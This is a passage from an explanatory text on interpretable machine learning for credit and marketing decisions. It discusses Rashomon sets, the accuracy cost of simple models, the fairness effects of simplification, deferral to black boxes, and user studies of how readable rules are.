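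Measuring a Rashomon set is often impractical, so Semenova and colleagues propose an indirect sign of its size. If several different methods do about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. They found this sign in experiments and did not prove that it is reliable.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

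Outcomes are noisy when chance decides part of them. A borrower who looks safe may lose their job the following month, and no model of the application data can predict this. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue in four steps that noise leads to large Rashomon sets and simple models:

1. Noise makes a model's mistakes more variable. Suppose a rule is wrong about 10% of people. If chance then reverses 20% of all outcomes, the rule is wrong about 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). The variance of its mistakes, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
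2. With more variable mistakes, the error on the training data is a worse guide to the error on new people.
3. An analyst who tests models on held-out people notices the gap and switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, cross-validation chose shallower trees.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best of that class. Each extra level of questions in a decision tree adds bad trees much faster than good ones.

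The researchers prove the first step for several kinds of noise. For the second step, they prove that an upper limit on the gap between training error and true error grows with the variance, though the gap itself may not. They prove the fourth step for full decision trees, under assumptions about the inputs and the end points, and their calculations on 19 datasets agree. They also prove that noise in the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, a kind of linear regression that penalises large weights. As they acknowledge, the general claim that noise enlarges Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. When they added noise to 12 datasets, the number of good trees increased on average.

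The argument has a weak point for lenders. The Rashomon ratio compares each model with the best of its own class, so a large share of two-question trees can be "good" even if all of them are much less accurate than a black box. Only the third step compares simple models with complex ones, and its result depends on how much data the analyst has. With data on 500,000 past customers, the complex class may well do better on the held-out test despite the noise. The researchers therefore go further than their proofs when they call the greater accuracy of black boxes a "false premise". On all 14 loan datasets, where outcomes are surely noisy, a pretrained network beat logistic regression.

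Bail decisions fit the argument better. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 criminal cases to build and test a scorecard for predicting missed court dates. It has only two inputs, yet it did almost as well as a random forest with 64. They estimate that, with a suitable cut-off, the scorecard would release 84% of defendants, compared with the 69% judges released, while the share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. They had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

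### When a restricted class loses accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that somebody has marked some of the available models as interpretable and that the learning algorithm must choose from those. The error of the chosen model on new people then has two parts:

error = lowest error possible in the class + excess error from choosing with limited data.

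Restricting the class can never reduce the first part, because the full class already contains the best interpretable model. It often reduces the second, because an algorithm with fewer models to choose from is less likely to pick one that fits the training data by luck. Simplicity reduces accuracy when the first part grows by more than the second shrinks.

Suppose the best possible black box is wrong about 20% of applicants and the best possible short rule list about 22%. Trained on 500 past customers, the black box has an error rate 5 points above its best and the list 1.5 points above its best, for totals of 25% and 23.5%. In the standard theory, the upper limit on this excess error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of customers, and this example assumes that the excess error is too.

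| Past customers | Black box | Short rule list |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 + 5.0 = 25.0% | 22 + 1.5 = 23.5% |
| 1,500 | 20 + 2.9 = 22.9% | 22 + 0.9 = 22.9% |
| 50,000 | 20 + 0.5 = 20.5% | 22 + 0.15 = 22.2% |

The list is better for a small lender and worse for a large one, even though applicants behave the same way in both cases. Similarly, boosted trees barely beat logistic regression in the credit benchmark with 750 customers.

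Noise also affects how much data a black box needs to overtake a simple model. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that if the complex class contains an almost perfect model, its excess error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of customers rather than to the square root of that number. The black box then needs much less data to overtake the simple model. So simple models have their best chance when outcomes are noisy and records are few.

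Requiring a simple model can also make learning slower. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rule sets with three rules. Computer scientists have proved that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no fast method can always find such a set, even when one fits the data perfectly. But because "or" distributes over "and", any such set is equivalent to a longer formula that is easy to find. For example, the rule set from the first section, "fewer than five accounts, or at least seven accounts and more than $1,000 of debt", becomes "(fewer than five accounts or at least seven) and (fewer than five accounts or more than $1,000 of debt)".

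With 20 yes/no columns, the longer formula for three rules can use up to 64,000 such brackets. It is harder to read, and the standard bounds on the number of customers needed to learn it are about 100 times higher. A lender with enough data could find an accurate formula quickly but still be unable to find the equivalent three rules.

### Interactions, smooth effects and many weak inputs

How much accuracy a simple model loses depends on its form and on the data. Three features of the data matter most.

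**Interactions.** Two facts interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In an earlier example, borrowers default when exactly one of two facts is true, and all four combinations are equally common. An additive model without terms for pairs can classify at most three of the four groups correctly, or 75% of borrowers. A list of three rules classifies everyone correctly. But if borrowers default when an odd number of six facts are true, a tree needs 64 end points to classify everyone correctly.

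**Smooth effects.** Suppose card use is spread evenly between 0% and 100% of the limit, and each borrower's chance of default equals the percentage used, so a borrower at 30% has a 30% chance. A single rule with a cut-off at 50% is right about 75% of borrowers, and no model can do better. But its AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a model that uses the exact percentage. Splitting card use into five equal ranges raises the AUC to 0.82. Here, a lender that never moves its cut-off loses nothing by using the single rule, but a lender that needs to rank applicants gets a less accurate ranking.

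Rules lose accuracy even at a fixed cut-off when two smooth effects add up. Suppose card use and the share of income that goes to debt are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and borrowers default if the sum is above 1. An additive model classifies every borrower correctly. The best single rule with two conditions, "both above one third", misclassifies about 17% of borrowers. The best set of five such rules misclassifies about 4.5%, because it has to approximate a diagonal line with steps.

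Short rule lists can lose accuracy when the evidence is spread across many weak inputs, because they have no room for them all. Suppose half of all applicants default, and a lender records 25 unrelated facts, each true of 60% of defaulters and 40% of other applicants. The best model using one fact is right 60% of the time, and the best model using five is right 68% of the time. Predicting default when at least 13 of the 25 facts are true is right 85% of the time. A clerk could still add up a 25-line scorecard, although nobody could take it in at a glance.

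Tests on real data also show that the cost depends on the form of the readable model. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared several methods by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each outcome and averages the results:

| Data | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Customer churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
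| Forest cover types | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On the credit data, logistic regression is close to XGBoost and the tree is further behind. On the churn data, the tree is close and logistic regression is far behind. Part of logistic regression's gap on the churn data may come from the cut-off, because F1 depends on it and few customers leave. The forest and gesture data differ from lending data in several ways, including having more than two outcomes and only numeric columns, so it's unclear from the table which difference matters most. The trees may also have been too large to read.

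### Benchmarks across many kinds of data

In a broader test, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. After extensive tuning of every method, totaling 68,500 runs, it found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is good evidence that a lender willing to use an additive model's curves need not give up much accuracy, but it doesn't show that a five-line rule list would do as well.

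Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with each other, so their benchmark can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing one over a black box. On 137 datasets with a numeric outcome, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually performed best. On 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, they found no stable ranking of the seven methods they tried. Those seven included logistic regression, two kinds of decision tree and two additive models, but no rule lists or scorecards.

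Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size, the balance of its outcomes and how close it was to linear. This worked for numerical outcomes but not for yes-or-no ones. Predicting default and predicting a purchase are both yes-or-no tasks, so a lender or marketer can't rely on general advice about which readable model to use and has to test several on its own customer data.

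### Equally good models that refuse different people

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a readable model, but it also makes the choice among models more arbitrary. The two best policies for the 100 borrowers, "refuse if M" and "refuse if U and M", differ by only two mistakes. If one more of the borrowers with only a missed payment had repaid, they would tie at 23 mistakes each. Yet the first policy refuses 30 people and the second refuses 20, so the ten borrowers with a missed payment and low card use get a loan only if the lender picks the second.

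Semenova and colleagues measure this with what they call pattern diversity, the average share of people about whom two models in the Rashomon set disagree. They prove an upper limit on it,

diversity ≤ 2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ,

where e is the error of the best model. With a tolerance of 1%, the limit is about 8% if the best model is wrong about 2% of people, and about 42% if it is wrong about 27%, as on the HELOC data. Actual disagreement may be far lower, but models have more room to disagree when outcomes are hard to predict. In most of the researchers' datasets, pattern diversity rose as they added noise. It stayed about the same on FICO's data, probably because those outcomes were already noisy.

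Black boxes have this problem too, but the disagreement is coarser with a short list of rules, because changing one rule reclassifies a whole group of people at once.

A large Rashomon set may contain models that also meet other requirements, such as fairness or a predicted risk that rises with the number of late payments. If two rule lists are equally accurate but using one of them would mean refusing fewer people from a disadvantaged group, the lender can choose that one without losing accuracy.

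### Can simplicity itself be unfair?

People often argue that readable models are fairer because outsiders can inspect them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a model can also hurt a disadvantaged group. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D:

| Recorded facts | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group D |
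|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and savings | 95% | 40 | 10 |
| Steady income only | 80% | 30 | 20 |
| Savings only | 70% | 20 | 30 |
| Neither | 50% | 10 | 40 |

Two applicants with the same facts are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. Members of group D are worse off only because fewer of them have good records.

A lender that uses a one-line rule about steady income can't tell the first two rows apart. It ranks these 100 applicants equally, and 87.5% of them would repay. If it can make only 50 loans, it has to choose among them at random. Other ways of ranking applicants give different results:

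| Ranking used for 50 loans | Would repay | Loans to group D |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income only | 87.5% | 15 |
| Steady income, with D applicants who have both facts first | 88.3% | 19 |
| Both facts, ignoring group | 95.0% | 10 |
| Steady income and group | 88.6% | 0 |

The second ranking is better than the first for both the lender and group D. It moves ten strong applicants from D to the top, whereas the one-line rule groups them with weaker ones. At 100 loans or more, it approves the same mix of people as the first ranking, so it is never worse. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove in their first theorem that every simple rule can be improved in this way.

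The last ranking illustrates their second theorem. Among applicants with a steady income, 88.6% of A and 85% of D would repay, because more of the A applicants also have savings. A lender that doesn't record savings can therefore improve its predictions by using group membership, which hurts D. If it recorded both facts, group membership would add nothing, so simplification gives the lender a reason to discriminate.

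Hiring offers a parallel. Some US localities barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a field experiment cited by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks then increased significantly. One interpretation is that employers without the records relied more on race.

The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- The recorded facts determine the chance of repaying, and group membership adds nothing.
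- The better a record is, the higher the ratio of A to D among people who have it. In the example, the ratios from the top row down are 4, 1.5, 0.67 and 0.25.
- Every combination of facts occurs in both groups, and no two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average by coincidence.
- The model gives all the people it groups together their true average.

In their general form, the theorems cover any rule list, tree or scorecard that ignores group membership and assigns the same risk to people whose true risks differ. They don't cover a typical additive model with continuous curves, which gives almost every applicant a separate score, so its errors come from wrong estimates rather than from averaging over different people.

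Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* proves a similar result without the assumption about ratios. It measures fairness by counting mistakes, with more weight on refusing good applicants from D and approving bad ones from A.

The best objection is that the improved ranking treats people differently because of their group. US law forbids lenders to base credit decisions on race or sex, so a lender couldn't legally use the second ranking if D were defined by either. Kleinberg and Mullainathan answer that the groups could be defined by something lenders are allowed to consider, such as living in a poor area, and that lawmakers should know the downsides of a ban.

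A more complex model that doesn't use group membership may be worse for D. In the example, using both facts raises repayment to 95% but cuts the loans to D from 15 to 10. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own worked example, the one-variable rule is also more equitable than the full model at some approval rates. According to the theorem, some complex rule is better for both the lender and the group, but the lender may not adopt it.

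The theorems also assume that the lender knows the true risks. In practice a complex model has to estimate them, and if few past customers came from D, its estimates for D may be poor. Finally, many short rules would replace a loan officer's judgement rather than a better model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that people also think in coarse categories, so the argument applies to the loan officer too.

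### Who gains when lenders adopt complex models?

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther (2022) used traditional models and machine learning to predict default on US mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their simulated mortgage market, the new models also widened differences in interest rates between and within groups. They attribute this mainly to the new models' greater flexibility in relating the inputs to default, and less to the models inferring borrowers' race from other data.

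The invented example shows how this can happen without any prejudice in the model. With 50 loans, the one-line rule gives every applicant with a steady income an even chance. On average it lends to 5 of the 10 D applicants who also have savings, and to 10 of the 20 who don't. The model that uses both facts lends to all 10 with savings and none of the other 20. Some members of D gain, but more lose. The example can't predict the result for a real lender, which could also use the better ranking to make more loans, as the earlier section on lending showed.

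### Readable rules for most people and a black box for the rest

In a partly interpretable model, a lender uses readable rules for the easy cases and a black box for the rest. The rules also determine which cases go to the black box, so an applicant can always see which model made the decision. The hybrid scorecard in the section on lending instead adds a correction from boosted trees to the score.

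Earlier versions used rule lists or linear models for the readable part. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, published a version with trees in November 2026. Each end point of the tree predicts yes, predicts no, or defers to the black box. Training minimises

error + λ × share of people deferred,

where λ is the price of leaving a person without a readable decision. Once the tree's questions are fixed, an end point defers if the black box's mistakes there, plus λ for each person, are fewer than the mistakes of the better yes-or-no prediction.

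Suppose a tree divides the 100 borrowers into those with a missed payment (30 people, 10 mistakes), those with high card use but no missed payment (30 people, 9 mistakes) and the rest (40 people, 3 mistakes). A black box that uses more facts about the borrowers makes 4, 7 and 2 mistakes in these groups.

| λ | The black box decides for | Share with a readable decision | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
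| 0.25 | Nobody | 100% | 22 |
| 0.10 | Missed payment | 70% | 16 |
| 0.05 | Missed payment or high card use | 40% | 14 |
| 0 | Everyone | 0% | 13 |

Deferring 30 people removes two thirds of the gap between the tree and the black box. A lender can cap the share of people deferred instead of setting the penalty λ. The cap is more flexible because some of the best combinations of accuracy and readability can't be reached with any value of λ.

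Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways to train decision trees that can defer some cases. One searches almost all possible trees and accounts for deferral throughout. Another grows the tree greedily but accounts for deferral at each split. The simplest trains an ordinary CART tree and only afterwards decides which end points should defer. On 15 real datasets, the three methods' errors were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on average. The differences reached 10.9 points on some small datasets, but no method was consistently better.

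They also prove a limit on the simplest method's error, which helps explain why it does so well. If the black box is about equally accurate for all kinds of people, and the ordinary tree is close to the best one, that error is at most about 12.5 points above the best possible for the same share of deferred people. The limit is loose, but much tighter when a small tree is already accurate. On artificial data where the black box was much better for some people than others, the two methods that plan for deferral did better than the simplest one.

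A high share of readable decisions can mislead a lender. At λ = 0.10 in the example, the tree decides for 70% of borrowers but approves all of them. Every refusal comes from the black box, so each refused applicant gets a post-hoc explanation. This is probably common, because the tree tends to defer groups where it makes many mistakes, and those rarely have very low risk. The lender could instead keep the tree's decision for borrowers with a missed payment and defer the other 70. It would then make 19 mistakes instead of 16, but the 30 people refused for a missed payment would get a reason they can check. The black box might still refuse some of the other 70.

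## How readable are rules to the people who must use them?

Counting rules and conditions shows how big a model is, but not whether a loan officer can apply it correctly or a manager will accept it. To find that out, somebody has to test the model on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of test:

| Test | Who takes part | Example in lending |
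|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Nobody | Count the rules in the list |
| Simple task | Lay people | Students use the list to classify two invented applicants |
| Real task | The actual users | Loan officers use the list at work, and the bank checks how good their decisions are |

Training methods rely on proxies for readability because a program can calculate them for millions of models. CORELS, for example, adds a fixed penalty for each rule. Such a proxy is useful only if people find models with fewer rules easier to use. Researchers can test this with little effort by giving people simple tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the number of rules, and recording mistakes and response times. These tests can't show what happens at a bank, where staff know more, have less time and face consequences for mistakes. Tests on real tasks can, but they take up staff time, and results from one bank's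 loan officers may not apply to its customers.

The studies below used simple tasks or asked people for their opinions.

### Tables and trees

In a decision table, each row is a combination of conditions, and every person fits exactly one row. The table of eight kinds of borrower in the section on refused applicants is an example. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with decision trees and two kinds of rules. Propositional rules use conditions on single inputs, such as "income under 20,000". Oblique rules compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a cut-off.

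The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and voted them the easiest to use. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) also report in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that larger models led to more mistakes, slower answers and less confidence, although the pattern was weaker in parts of the experiment.

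A lender with a very small model could print it as a table. A table for three yes/no facts has at most eight rows, but one for ten facts can have 1,024, so a larger table is readable only if most of its rows can be merged.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied what makes one tree harder to understand than another. They wrote 98 questions about small trees that sort animals into familiar classes such as mammals and birds. The 11 main trees had between 3 and 11 end points. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered every question: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists. Each participant saw the questions within a task in a different order, so that practice didn't favour any one tree.

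| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Work out which facts would have to change for another result | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Find an unusual property of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

A refused applicant who wants to know how to get approved faces the third task. Experts got 96% of these questions right and students 83%. Most applicants have probably had less practice with trees than those students. The gap was wider for the last task, where experts got 89% right and students 64%. An analyst looking for something odd in a model faces a similar task. The two groups did equally well at checking statements.

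Piltaver and colleagues found that question depth, or how far down the tree a person has to read to find the answer, had the strongest influence. When people classified animals, greater question depth significantly lengthened response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and made the question seem harder in 16 of 18. The total number of end points mattered less, and hardly at all when the answer was near the top. They therefore suggest putting the most important information and the most common cases at the top.

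By contrast, the bank's list of likely subscribers in the first section starts with the best prospects, and 74% of the customers reach the last line. A clerk who looks up one customer at a time would read 5.4 of the six rules on average. This order still suits a bank that phones people from the top down, so the best order depends on how the staff use the list.

Piltaver and colleagues' results also support the common use of the number of end points as a proxy for how easy a tree is to understand. When people rated the 11 trees on ease of understanding, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of end points, but only 0.57 with depth. The results don't justify conclusions about a tree with 200 end points, since the raters found none of the 11 trees really difficult.

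Presentation mattered about as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points, and a tree with 4 end points to one with 10 by 1.92. They preferred meaningful names for inputs and classes by 1.54 points. A lender can draw the tree and use meaningful names without losing accuracy. Piltaver and colleagues want their results confirmed on real problems with many numeric inputs, such as bank loans.

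### Why ordered rules are harder

Piltaver and colleagues also found that people were slower and less accurate when they checked a negated statement, and that negation had a larger effect than question depth or tree size. This is a bad sign for rule lists, because every line after the first has an unwritten condition that no earlier line applies.

Wang tested several kinds of rule model with a quiz that 70 undergraduates in a machine-learning class took for course credit. Four failed a screening question about rules, which left 66. The models predicted credit card defaults. Each student saw one model from each of five methods, with instructions and an example, and used each model to classify two customers.

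| Method | Average conditions | Average inputs | Students' accuracy | Students' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's multi-value rule sets | 10 | 5 | Joint highest | Shortest |
| Bayesian rule sets | 17 | 8 | Joint highest | Slightly longer |
| Bayesian rule lists | 15 | 10 | Lowest | Third |
| RIPPER | 23 | 12 | In between | More than twice the shortest |
| CBA, an older rule learner | 35 | 6 | In between | More than twice the shortest |

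Model size seems to explain how long students took, since the two methods with the most conditions took the longest. But it doesn't explain accuracy, because students made the most mistakes with the rule lists, which had fewer conditions than the Bayesian rule sets and far fewer than CBA's models. Wang suspects that the chain of "else if" lines confused the students. The models differed in other ways too, and Wang designed the survey and helped to develop both winning methods. The test was also short, with only two customers per model.

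In a study reported in Bastani, Kim and Bastani's *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about two simplified versions of a black box that predicts diabetes. One was a rule list and the other was a much larger decision tree, with 31 nodes (questions and end points together). One question tested whether the students noticed that, because of the order of the rules, only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only 65% did, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree. Over all five questions, the students did significantly better with the tree (p = 0.02).

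This experiment is confounded because the students saw the tree as a diagram and the list as lines of program code. Piltaver and colleagues' participants strongly preferred diagrams to text, so some of the gap may come from the layout. Bastani and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which produced the tree. But in a second test, about balancing a pole on a cart, they found no significant difference between a tree and an unordered rule set. Both results fit the idea that the order of the rules is a large part of the problem.

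The difficulty depends on what the reader wants to know. A clerk who classifies one customer can stop at the first line that matches. A marketing manager is more likely to ask about a group, for example how likely people under 30 without a housing loan are to buy the deposit. Line 3 of the bank's list gives 25%, but some of these customers fit line 1, where the chance is 65%. The manager has to combine both lines, but the list doesn't show how many of these customers fit line 1.

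### From 42 inputs to a tally

Lumadjeng and colleagues measured both what people think of simpler models and what each simplification costs. They started from the formula in the first section that multiplies 42 inputs together, each raised to its own power. They trained it on data about 395,492 loans, of which 10.1% ended in default, and derived four simpler versions:

- The pruned formula keeps only the inputs with the largest powers. The program keeps as few as it can while the PR-AUC on held-back loans stays within 0.01 of the full formula's. In the version that people later read, seven were left.
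- The directional rule keeps the same inputs but replaces each power with +1 or −1, so it records only whether an input raises or lowers the risk.
- The scorecard replaces each input with a yes/no condition, cut at the median, and gives it between 1 and 5 points.
- The tally gives every condition one point.

Pruning the smallest powers limits how much the score changes. The logarithm of the score is a sum in which each input contributes its power times its own logarithm. Lumadjeng and colleagues scale all inputs to between 0.01 and 10.01, so these logarithms are within 4.6 of zero. Deleting an input with a power of 0.05 therefore changes the logarithm of the score by at most 0.23 for any borrower. The pruned model may still predict less well than before.

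They repeated the exercise on three other financial datasets and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. The figures are PR-AUCs, which have to be compared with the base rate:

| Data | Base rate | Full formula | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Fraudulent accounts | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
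| Card default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning the formulas barely reduced their performance. As a check, Lumadjeng and colleagues trained formulas limited to a few inputs from the start. These used nearly the same inputs as the pruned formulas and performed about as well.

Dropping the sizes of the powers hurt performance on the loan data, where they differ a lot. In the version shown to participants, interest received has a power of 1.92 and outstanding principal has a power of −0.12. Interest received therefore counts 16 times as much as outstanding principal in the pruned formula, but the directional rule counts them equally. On the card-default data, where the information is spread over 10 to 13 inputs, the directional rule did as well as the full formula.

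Turning the inputs into yes/no conditions hurt performance the most on all four datasets. A condition that splits borrowers at the median puts about half of them on each side, so it can't pick out the riskiest tenth by itself. The seven-line loan scorecard also has only 18 possible totals, from 0 to 17, for roughly 79,000 test loans. The results were worst for card fraud, where the inputs are mathematical combinations of the original facts.

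Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed every cut-off at the median to isolate the effect of the yes/no conditions, and they say the results don't show the best each form can do. The drop from 0.885 to 0.329 therefore doesn't measure what a lender loses by using a scorecard. Methods such as FasterRisk choose the conditions and points to fit the data. On the HELOC data, binarising with well-chosen cut-offs even made logistic regression more accurate.

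The seven-input version also exposes a problem with the loan data that an analyst could easily overlook in a formula with 42 inputs. The seven inputs are income, interest received, total payment, last payment, time since the last payment, time since the loan began and outstanding principal. Except for income, none of these exists until the lender has paid out the money, so the lender can't use the formula to decide who gets a loan. The lender could at most use it to monitor existing loans, and a long time since the last payment is close to the definition of default. Call length causes the same problem in the telemarketing data.

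### A good rule can be a poor summary

A simplified model can predict well but rank people differently from the original. Lumadjeng and colleagues use Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings match. Tau is 1 if two models put all pairs of people in the same order and −1 if they always disagree. On the card-default data, the directional rule was as accurate as the full formula, but its tau was only 0.744. If there are no ties, this means the two models order about 13% of pairs differently. A lender could use the directional rule to make decisions, but it shouldn't present the rule as an explanation of decisions that the full formula made.

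The lender can estimate this fidelity before building the rule. Let β be the list of fitted powers, d the list of +1s and −1s that replaces them (with 0 for a dropped input), and Σ the covariance matrix of the logarithms of the inputs, which records how they vary together. The correlation between the two models' log-scores is

ρ = βᵀΣd / (√(βᵀΣβ) × √(dᵀΣd)),

and if the logarithms follow a bell-shaped distribution, tau is (2/π) × arcsin(ρ). For card fraud, ρ averaged 0.82, which gives a tau of 0.61, the same as the observed value. Over the 15 models for loan default, card default and card fraud, the average error was 0.017. The prediction failed on the fraudulent accounts, with an average error of 0.236, because the main inputs there are small counts and many customers get the same score.

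Lumadjeng and colleagues also adjusted every version's scores to match observed default or fraud rates, and the resulting risk estimates were reliable on average. This is a weak test when the outcome is rare, because a model that gave every card payment the same 0.17% risk of fraud would pass it but be useless for finding fraud.

### What finance staff and AI researchers preferred

Lumadjeng and colleagues then showed the four simpler versions of the loan and account-fraud models to 36 people in an anonymous survey. They compared 14 people who worked in finance or risk, three of whom also did AI research, with 20 other AI researchers, and left out two people who had neither background. Respondents rated how easy each version was to understand and chose the one they would use in practice, without seeing how accurate the versions were.

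Between 92% and 100% of the answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, whichever version people were reading. The respondents found all three simplified rules easier than the pruned formula. They disagreed about which one to use:

| Version chosen for practical use | Finance and risk | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
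| Pruned formula | 14% | 10% |

Each person chose twice, once for loans and once for fraud, so the 57% is 16 of 28 choices. The difference between the groups is probably too large to be chance, even if we count each person only once. But 14 people are too few to represent a profession, and Lumadjeng and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

The comprehension questions were also easy. The directional rule for loans begins with "Predict default when total interest received is high", so a reader asked how high interest affects the prediction can just repeat the rule. Applying the rule is much harder, because it gives no threshold for "high" and the underlying model still multiplies and divides exact values.

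Suppose a two-input version predicts default when card use is high and time in work is short, and the model scores borrowers by dividing card use by months in work. A borrower who uses 90% of the limit and has worked for 30 months scores 3, and one who uses 40% and has worked for 10 months scores 4. The second borrower counts as riskier, although 40% doesn't seem high. A loan officer who reads the sentence as an ordinary rule, in which every condition has to hold, will often disagree with the model. Finance staff therefore can't apply the version they liked best by hand, while the scorecard and the tally need only simple addition.

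The AI researchers' choice has the opposite problem, because they preferred the versions that were easiest to calculate, which had PR-AUCs of about 0.3 on the loan data, against 0.885 for the pruned formula. People who knew this might have chosen differently. A survey could test this by showing the accuracy of each version next to it, and Lumadjeng and colleagues suggest larger studies in which people make decisions.

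### Do people want shorter rules?

People can use a rule correctly and still not believe it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is very comprehensible but not justifiable.

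They tested whether shorter rules are more plausible. They used rule-learning programs to generate 158 pairs of rules, one short and one long, that mostly applied to about as many cases and were about equally reliable. Then they paid people in the US, the UK and Canada seven cents per answer to say which rule in a pair was more plausible. The first experiment collected 1,002 answers from 258 people. A positive correlation means that they found longer rules more plausible:

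| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Correlation with length | After a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths by country | 80 | 0.05 | |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People did not prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects, and they preferred longer ones on two. One explanation is a known error in reasoning, in which extra detail makes a description more convincing even though it makes it less likely to be true. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of these participants, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

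Another explanation is that people misread "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues", the guests include friends who are not colleagues, so a reader may think each extra condition makes a rule cover more cases. To check this, Fürnkranz and colleagues added quiz questions about rules whose conditions can't all be true at once, and let only people who passed take part. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms.

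The refusal notices discussed earlier have the same ambiguity, because they can list two facts without making clear that the rule applies only when both are true. A lender can avoid this by writing "you met both of these conditions".

Extra conditions can also be useful. The rule that an animal with a trunk is an elephant is enough to identify one, but it leaves out size, ears and tusks. Fürnkranz and colleagues call such a rule discriminative, and they call a rule characteristic if it lists everything the members of a group have in common. A lender needs only a discriminative rule to make a decision, but a marketing manager writing an advertisement for a group of customers would learn more from a characteristic one.

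Earlier studies disagree in the same way. Kononenko (1993) found that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a model that showed weights for all the facts. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that students understood larger models more easily when the subject was labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller models more easily when it was contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. A short rule may therefore suit an applicant better than it suits an experienced loan officer, who expects a model to consider everything a colleague would.

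In a 2014 review of readable models, Freitas also points out the drawbacks of measuring comprehensibility by size alone. Piltaver and colleagues cite this review and add, citing a 1994 paper by Elomaa, that relying on size alone can lead to models too simple to be accurate or comprehensible.

Both sides can be right because they measured different things. Huysmans and colleagues, Piltaver and colleagues, and Wang tested how correctly and quickly people used models, and smaller models mostly did better. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested which rules people would accept. Acceptance is a risky target for a lender because adding a condition may make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate.

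A lender can keep a rule short and display supporting facts next to it. Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) did this with medical rules, adding facts that differed between two groups of patients but were not part of the rule, and doctors found the rules more plausible. The lender would have to label the extra facts clearly, because they didn't contribute to the decision and don't belong in a refusal letter.

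### Which numbers people notice

Rule lists often include a percentage and a number of people on each line. In a third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added such figures to the pairs of rules about films. For example, one rule classified English-language films as bad and was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). The longer rule classified only English-language films from 2010 as bad and was right for 29 of 55 (53%).

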